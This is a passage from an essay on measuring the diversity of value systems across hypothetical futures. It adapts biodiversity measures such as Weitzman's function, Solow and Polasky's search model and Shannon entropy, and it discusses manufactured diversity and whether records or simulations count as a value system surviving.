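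If a value system is treated as a library, its books might be arguments, rituals, ways of settling disputes or ways of raising children. Two doctrines that always lead to the same choices can then still differ a great deal, because their reasons are among the books. The natural measure of diversity counts each distinct book once, with more weight for books that are more worth reading. Weitzman's function gives the same total only if the libraries share books in the nested pattern of a family tree.

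Solow and Polasky's purpose, the search for a cure for a disease, leads to a different calculation. They assume that a second cure would add nothing. Each species has the same unknown probability p of being a cure. If species j is a cure, the probability that i is one too is p + (1 − p)f(d<sub>ij</sub>), where f is 1 for identical species and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. These probabilities don't determine the chance that a large set contains a cure, but they imply a lower bound:

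$$\Pr(\text{at least one cure}) \ge \frac{pV}{1-p+pV}$$

Here V is their diversity score, a sum of weights. Suppose each value system has a 10 per cent chance of containing the answer to some future problem, and f(d) = exp(−d). The chance of having the answer is then at least 10 per cent in the locked-in future, 17.6 per cent in the competitive future, 18.1 per cent in the two-bloc future and 28.4 per cent in the four-way future. Polasky, Solow and Broadus (1993), in *Searching for uncertain benefits and the conservation of biological diversity*, had already described a model in which someone who cares only about keeping such options open prefers diversity.

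How quickly f falls can change which collection scores higher. Solow and Polasky compared three very different kinds of plant with nine similar ones, all from a group that may contain cancer-fighting compounds or from its presumed relatives. Weitzman's function gives the three a higher score, 38.8 to 25.8. Solow and Polasky's own measure also gives the three a higher score when the similarity scale s is 10 (2.32 to 1.50), but it gives the nine a higher score when s is 2 (3.66 to 3.00). Chemists could in principle find out how often related plants share a useful compound, but nobody has comparable data on how often similar value systems contain the same answer.

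The search model suits practical questions, such as how to run a fair court, because several traditions could each have a good answer. It doesn't suit the question of which value system is correct, if only one can be. Suppose exactly one of the 24 rankings of the original four goods is correct and all are equally likely. The competitive future then has a 3 in 24 chance of containing it and the two-bloc future has a 2 in 24 chance, so the right measure is the number of rankings in each future, regardless of the distances between them. If a ranking one swap away from the correct one is good enough, these two futures each cover 8 of the 24 possibilities and the four-way future covers 16.

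In *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy*, Weitzman uses a different measure for a different purpose. He considers farmers who profit from planting the highest-yielding crop. The more widely they plant it, the more likely a new disease is to evolve and attack it everywhere. He proves that resistance to this kind of collapse corresponds to Shannon entropy, −Σp<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>, which depends on shares and ignores distances. If wkbg takes 97 per cent of the four-way future, entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.17.

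A value system could be vulnerable in a similar way, for instance to a demagogue who knows how to exploit its adherents. But entropy probably overstates the diversity of the competitive future, because three growth-first powers may well fall for the same demagogue.

### Valuing kinds for their own sake

Some people think it is good for different kinds of things to exist, whatever use anyone makes of them. Baum and Owe trace the idea back at least to Aquinas, who wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels may not be better than an angel and a stone. To test it, they imagine that the universe is about to vanish, except for one capsule that nobody will ever open. They would rather put a cup, a ball and a shoe in it than three cups. They still prefer variety when the objects are unknown and never existed before, which suggests that the value doesn't come from any connection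 with human history.

Baum and Owe would also prefer people with diverse moral views in the capsule, if everyone's life would be equally good either way. That condition matters more for values than for cups because, outside a capsule, people act on their values. Someone confident in wkbg will expect holders of gbkw to spend their resources badly. Baum and Owe found no earlier work on whether moral diversity is valuable in itself. They conclude that many types of diversity have some intrinsic value, but that this value may be weak compared with others.

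The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that concern for diversity can't explain why some environmentalists mind every extinction so much, since losing one species among millions barely reduces diversity. They must also value the species itself. Someone who values each value system in this way should count them, or at least treat even close relatives as quite dissimilar. Weitzman's function is a better fit for someone who cares about how different the kinds are, such as a person who thinks that an angel and a stone are better than an angel and a deity.

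The next table applies one plausible measure for each purpose, with equal shares:

| Purpose | Measure | Locked-in | Competitive | Two-bloc | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping information | Pairwise comparisons realized | 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Having an answer available | Solow and Polasky, s = 1 | 1 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Resisting collapse | Entropy | 0 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Existence of different kinds | Weitzman's function above d0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

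The purpose also affects whether a newcomer should contribute less as the set grows. Simpson (2002), in *Definitions of Biodiversity and Measures of Its Value*, points out that search usually has diminishing returns, but that other purposes may not. In his example, a fixed resource is split equally among N elements, and the total benefit is

$$N^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

where a higher ρ means that the elements are better substitutes for one another. If ρ is 2/3, the benefit is √N and each new element adds less than the one before. If ρ is 1/4, the benefit is N³, so the second element adds 7 and the third adds 19.

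This weakens Nehring and Puppe's complaint that contributions can rise under Weitzman's function. The complaint is fair if value systems are like libraries or possible cures, but less convincing if they complement each other, as the two sides of a debate do. Even then, the contributions rise because of how the function orders distances, and there is no reason to expect those rises to match real complementarities.

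### Whether measurement can be neutral

Bossert and colleagues think we can measure diversity in general and decide in each context whether it is desirable. Their example of a new left-wing party makes this plausible. The party adds a lot of diversity to voters' options in a country with four similar right-wing parties and a centrist one, but little in a country that already has four similar left-wing parties. Even voters who loathe the party can agree with this.

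Baumgärtner (2007) argues in *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements* that measuring biodiversity requires judgements about biodiversity and its role in ecological and economic systems. He rejects the conventional view that scientists first measure biodiversity neutrally and economists value it afterwards. He also finds systematic differences between the measures that ecologists and economists use. Solow and Polasky note that ecologists traditionally looked at how common each species is and ignored how different the species are.

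Both positions are partly right. Once someone has fixed the units, features, weights and function, the score is a matter of fact. Economists can likewise calculate a price index without approving of what people buy, but they first have to decide which goods to include. The ugly duckling theorem shows that a diversity measure also needs some choice of features. That choice doesn't have to be a moral one, since an analyst could use the features that best predict how powers will vote. With value systems, though, the features are what people disagree about, so a set that all sides would accept is much harder to find than an acceptable basket of goods.

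Nehring and Puppe's formula can serve either view. Weights taken from someone's choices between uncertain futures reflect how much that person values each attribute, while weights taken from a ranking of how often different sets occur reflect a way of measuring. Two analysts could therefore publish the same number, but only the one who took the weights from choices would be claiming that the higher-scoring future is better.

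In *Diversity and the good*, the philosopher Gregory Mikkelson tries to connect diversity and goodness more directly, using one framework for ecology, economics and ethics. In this framework, part of the benefit of diversity comes from diminishing returns at a lower level, such as that of individual projects. If each project's output is the square root of its resources, one project with one unit of resources produces 1, while four projects with a quarter of a unit each produce 4 × √0.25 = 2. The framework also allows for effects at the level of the whole system, which it uses to quantify how much a whole exceeds the sum of its parts.

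If the projects belong to four civilizations, this is an argument for dividing resources among them. But the argument depends only on the number of projects and their shares, not on the distances between them. It also assumes that all the outputs are good and can be added up. Diminishing returns apply to cruelty too, so dividing resources among four cruel projects would do twice as much harm as giving them all to one.

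Some philosophers of biology, such as Carlos Santana, doubt that biodiversity is a useful single quantity. One reason is that biologists have so many rival measures of it. Bocchi, in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices*, replies that this inference tacitly assumes that a measurement simply reflects an existing property, and that scientists first define a concept and then measure it, without the measuring changing the definition. Bocchi thinks that science often doesn't work this way, so having many measures doesn't show that the concept is useless.

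The history of temperature supports that reply. Early thermometers with different liquids disagreed, but physicists improved the instruments and the concept together, and the readings eventually converged. Measures of diversity serve conflicting purposes, and more research won't make someone who fears collapse want the same measure as someone who loves variety. Bocchi's argument is a good defence of continuing to study diversity, but it doesn't support any particular score. Until one purpose is clearly more important, it is safer to claim that a future "keeps more moral traditions alive" or "leaves fewer people under one doctrine" than that it is more diverse.

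### Diversity made to order

A ruler who wants a high score may be able to manufacture it, since a regime that can design loyal citizens could presumably also design a few dissidents. Suppose wkbg governs everything in the locked-in future. The ruler founds three villages of a hundred people each and raises their children to hold kbgw, bgwk and gwkb. Weitzman's function then gives d0 + 10, the same as for the four-way future, although the villagers control nothing.

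A measure that uses shares makes this trick much less effective. Even if each village held 1 per cent of the world's resources, the effective number of value systems at order 2 and s = 1 would be only 1.06. But the same measure gives almost no weight to an ancient community of a few hundred people, and such communities often most need protection.

We could instead count only value systems that people developed for their own reasons. Baum and Owe discuss Joachim Boldt's argument that awe at nature's variety is a reason to protect existing species, but not to create new ones with biotechnology. A sense of kinship with other living things could be a reason to do either. Respect for what earlier generations built would, like awe, be a reason to protect an old tradition but not to found the villages.

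Whether manufactured diversity is a fraud depends on why one wants diversity. Someone searching for answers should welcome it, because a newly invented doctrine might contain one. Someone who wants to preserve information will find little in a doctrine that nobody has argued over or lived by. Someone who values kinds for their own sake has no obvious reason to care where they came from, and may have to accept that filling the world with invented moralities would improve it. The philosopher Katie McShane warns that a natural world with too many different kinds could lose all unity. Baum and Owe reply that this would be bad because ecosystems would stop working, which leaves open whether the variety itself would be bad.

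A diversity score can also change behaviour even if no one creates a new doctrine. If distinctive groups get more protection, a sect has a reason to exaggerate its differences from its neighbours, and its leaders have a reason to discourage compromise. Using distances from before the policy began would reduce this incentive, but it would also ignore any real moral discovery made since then. An analyst might therefore add new value systems, but only after people have held them freely for a generation or two.

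### What counts as survival

Weitzman counted a crane species as lost if it disappeared from the wild, even if it could survive in zoos. He noted that cranes breed in captivity, though with very different success rates, so their survival in general was less of a problem than their survival in the wild.

A value system can also survive in something like captivity, or only as a record. Suppose wkbg governs the locked-in future, but its archives contain accurate accounts of the other three value systems from the four-way future. The score is d0 + 10 if the accounts count as survivors and d0 if they don't. A compromise is to treat each account as a value system with some probability of revival. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance, expected diversity is d0 + 3.1. But if the lock-in is complete, nobody will ever adopt another value system, so the probability of revival is zero however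 good the archives are.

A record is most useful to someone who wants to preserve information, though it can miss a lot. Inquisitors wrote down what Cathars confessed, but a historian can't learn from those records everything a child in a Cathar household would have picked up. For someone searching for answers, a record is enough if people can still understand it and are willing to act on it. It doesn't help someone who wants powerful actors to hold different values.

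Simulations are harder to classify. A program that predicts what a Cathar would say is a very good record, since it can describe Cathar values without holding them, just as a novelist can write a convincing inquisitor without sharing his values. But if a simulation contained agents who cared about things and chose accordingly, those agents would have a value system in the ordinary sense. They would resemble a small community on a reserve, and their influence would depend on whether anything outside the simulation responded to them.

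Records may be the best way to preserve a value system that prizes cruelty. Historians can study why people were drawn to it and how it spread without anyone having to live under it. This gives up whatever value there is in people still holding it, but few would miss that value in this case.

For other value systems, counting only living adherents creates a problem that doesn't arise with cranes. Baum and Owe describe a thought experiment by Neil Levy in which a machine painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. They may be better off, yet many people feel that something bad has happened when the culture disappears. A diversity score can reflect that loss. But a planner who gave the score too much weight would have a reason to keep people from using the machine, or to keep their children from hearing about other ways to live.
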